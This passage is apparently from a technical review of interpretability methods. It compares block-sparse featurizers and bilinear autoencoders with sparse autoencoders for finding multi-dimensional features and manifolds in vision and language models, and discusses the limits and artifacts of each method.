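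They also measured how many dimensions the blocks used. The blocks' average stable rank, which compares the total variation with the variation along the strongest direction, levelled off near three, even when blocks had 16 directions. They conclude that DINOv3's concepts are typically two- to four-dimensional. But the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used around 10 of the 16 dimensions when measured by effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight. The weaker directions could be part of the same concept or belong to other features.

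Blocks also detected ImageNet categories better than single latents did. However, the researchers used labelled images to choose the best direction within a block for each category, whereas a single latent has only one direction.

A more direct test of tiling used the image classifier InceptionV1, which has neurons that detect curves at different orientations. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, as does each SAE latent. But a single block of 16 directions stayed active at every orientation. As the orientation made one full turn, the block's contribution traced several circles at once, going round the first once, the second twice and the third three times. These three circles accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the contribution's variance.

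The higher harmonics come from the network. When the researchers replaced everything except the first circle with random noise of equal energy, the second and third harmonics fell to 0.04% each. But the block changes the proportions, since the first circle accounts for only 44% of the variance in the network's raw response.

Another experiment used renderings of twelve 3D models lit by a moving sun. The length of one block's coefficient vector followed the amount of light on the object, regardless of the object. A single latent could in principle also track a variable stored as magnitude in this way. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to split lighting among many latents, but this experiment didn't include an SAE.

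They also steered the image generator SDXL by setting a "pretzel" block to different values that occur in real activations, which produced differently shaped pretzels. The evidence is a set of example images.

### Language models

Fel and colleagues report no results on language models and suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a poor match. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post about the method, Fel, Kowal and Byun add that block sparsity is unlikely to be right everywhere.

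Dalili and Mahdavi also applied a block-sparse method, SASA, to GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Its loss penalises the sum of each block's singular values, which favours blocks that use fewer dimensions than they have available. In Mistral-7B, a single block represented all twelve months as a ring in calendar order.

Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 SAE latents and 8 SASA blocks that responded to month names. Two of the 8 blocks supplied 67% of the blocks' combined length on month names, while 12 of the 77 latents supplied 28% of the latents' combined activation. On GPT-2, SASA had less feature absorption than SAEs but worse reconstruction. They also prove that SASA's objective favours one block per feature, but only in an idealised case with a single feature. These results, too, come from the method's developers.

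*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies BSFs to models that control robots from images and written instructions. It reports blocks for language, perception, and progress through a task.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Blocks keep the linear decoder of an SAE. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, instead make each latent a product of two readings:

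$$f_j(x) = (l_j\cdot x)(r_j\cdot x).$$

The autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activation vector $x$ itself. It rebuilds all the products of pairs of its entries, using the encoder's weights in transposed form as the decoder. Adding latents together gives another quadratic expression, and some of these describe curves. For the weekday circle, the latents $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ add up to

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = r^2,$$

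which is the same for every day.

| Unit | Output at radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Standard latent with direction $\varphi$ and threshold $t$ | $r\cos(\theta-\varphi)$ if above $t$, otherwise 0 |
| Block of two directions | $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$ |
| Sum of two bilinear latents | $r^2$ |

The bilinear sum therefore detects the whole circle but does not show a vector's position on it. Doubling the intensity quadruples the sum's output. To see the position, researchers project activation vectors onto the directions the sum uses. Dooms and Gauderis used this method to find an off-centre circle for the first digits of years in one language model.

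The products are the same for $x$ and $-x$. If an activation vector contained only a point on a circle of twelve evenly spaced months, January and July would have the same products. In practice, products with other parts of the vector can distinguish them.

The two methods also make different assumptions about how features combine. A BSF models the activation vector as a sum of a few points from small subspaces, while a bilinear autoencoder models the products as a sum of a few patterns. When features with vectors $u$ and $v$ add together in the activation vector, the products include cross terms between $u$ and $v$, so they are not just the sum of each feature's own terms.

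To avoid shrinkage, Dooms and Gauderis replace the L1 penalty with one based on the ratio of a latent's L1 norm to its L2 norm over a batch. Halving all of the latent's outputs leaves this ratio unchanged.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that learn which products to combine, so the number of directions can vary between latents. On Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, these combined latents reconstructed better than latents limited to one direction. When autoencoders differed only in their sparsity penalty, 15% to 50% of their individual latents agreed, but the spaces those latents covered agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. The researchers haven't yet tested whether changing these latents affects the model's behaviour.

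### Artifacts that remain

Fel and colleagues argue that the many latents an SAE uses for a curve are an artifact of the SAE. The InceptionV1 result supports this, since a different method covers the same curve with one unit. But blocks can also divide a manifold arbitrarily. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random seed, some manifolds needed one block in one run and two in another. Every feature fitted in a single block in at least one run, so none inherently required splitting.

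Matching the number of blocks to the number of features didn't prevent the splits, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four caused every feature to split. The two blocks usually covered perpendicular parts of a manifold, whereas tiles cover different stretches of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

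They also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model. Removing blocks had the expected effects, but they had to remove quite a few at once because most features were spread over several blocks. The examples that Fel and colleagues present for curves and lighting are tidier, with a single block for each.

The researcher must also choose the block size in advance. Fel and colleagues use description length and stable rank to guide the choice, but these give one size for the whole dictionary, and features differ in dimension. In a dictionary of three-direction blocks, a one-dimensional feature leaves two directions free for other features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate linear features in one block.

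The objective encourages this when features occur together. Suppose two unrelated features have perpendicular directions. Putting them in one block instead of two lowers the penalty from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$ whenever both are present, without changing the reconstruction. In the shared block, the coefficients lie at an angle of 45° when the features' strengths are 1 and 1, and about 27° when they are 2 and 1. A researcher could mistake this angle for a position on a continuous variable, although the network stores two separate intensities.

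Mixing block sizes is one possible solution, but Jerpelea and Ananthram couldn't get it to work. They trained a dictionary with blocks of one, two and three directions and tried four rules for selecting blocks. Depending on the rule, training favoured either the largest or the smallest blocks. They calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would have a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training didn't reach it. The rank penalty of Dalili and Mahdavi is another option, but it only limits how much of a block is used and doesn't stop unrelated features from sharing the block.

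Even a block that holds exactly one feature describes only the space around the feature's manifold. A circle and a filled disk, for example, span the same plane, so both need the same two directions. Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity by assuming that coefficients are spread evenly through a ball, not along a curve. To steer SDXL along the curved shapes inside its blocks, they had to fit a separate map to the points after training. A block could put Llama's seven weekday clusters in one plane, but the researcher would still have to find out whether the model uses the gaps between them.
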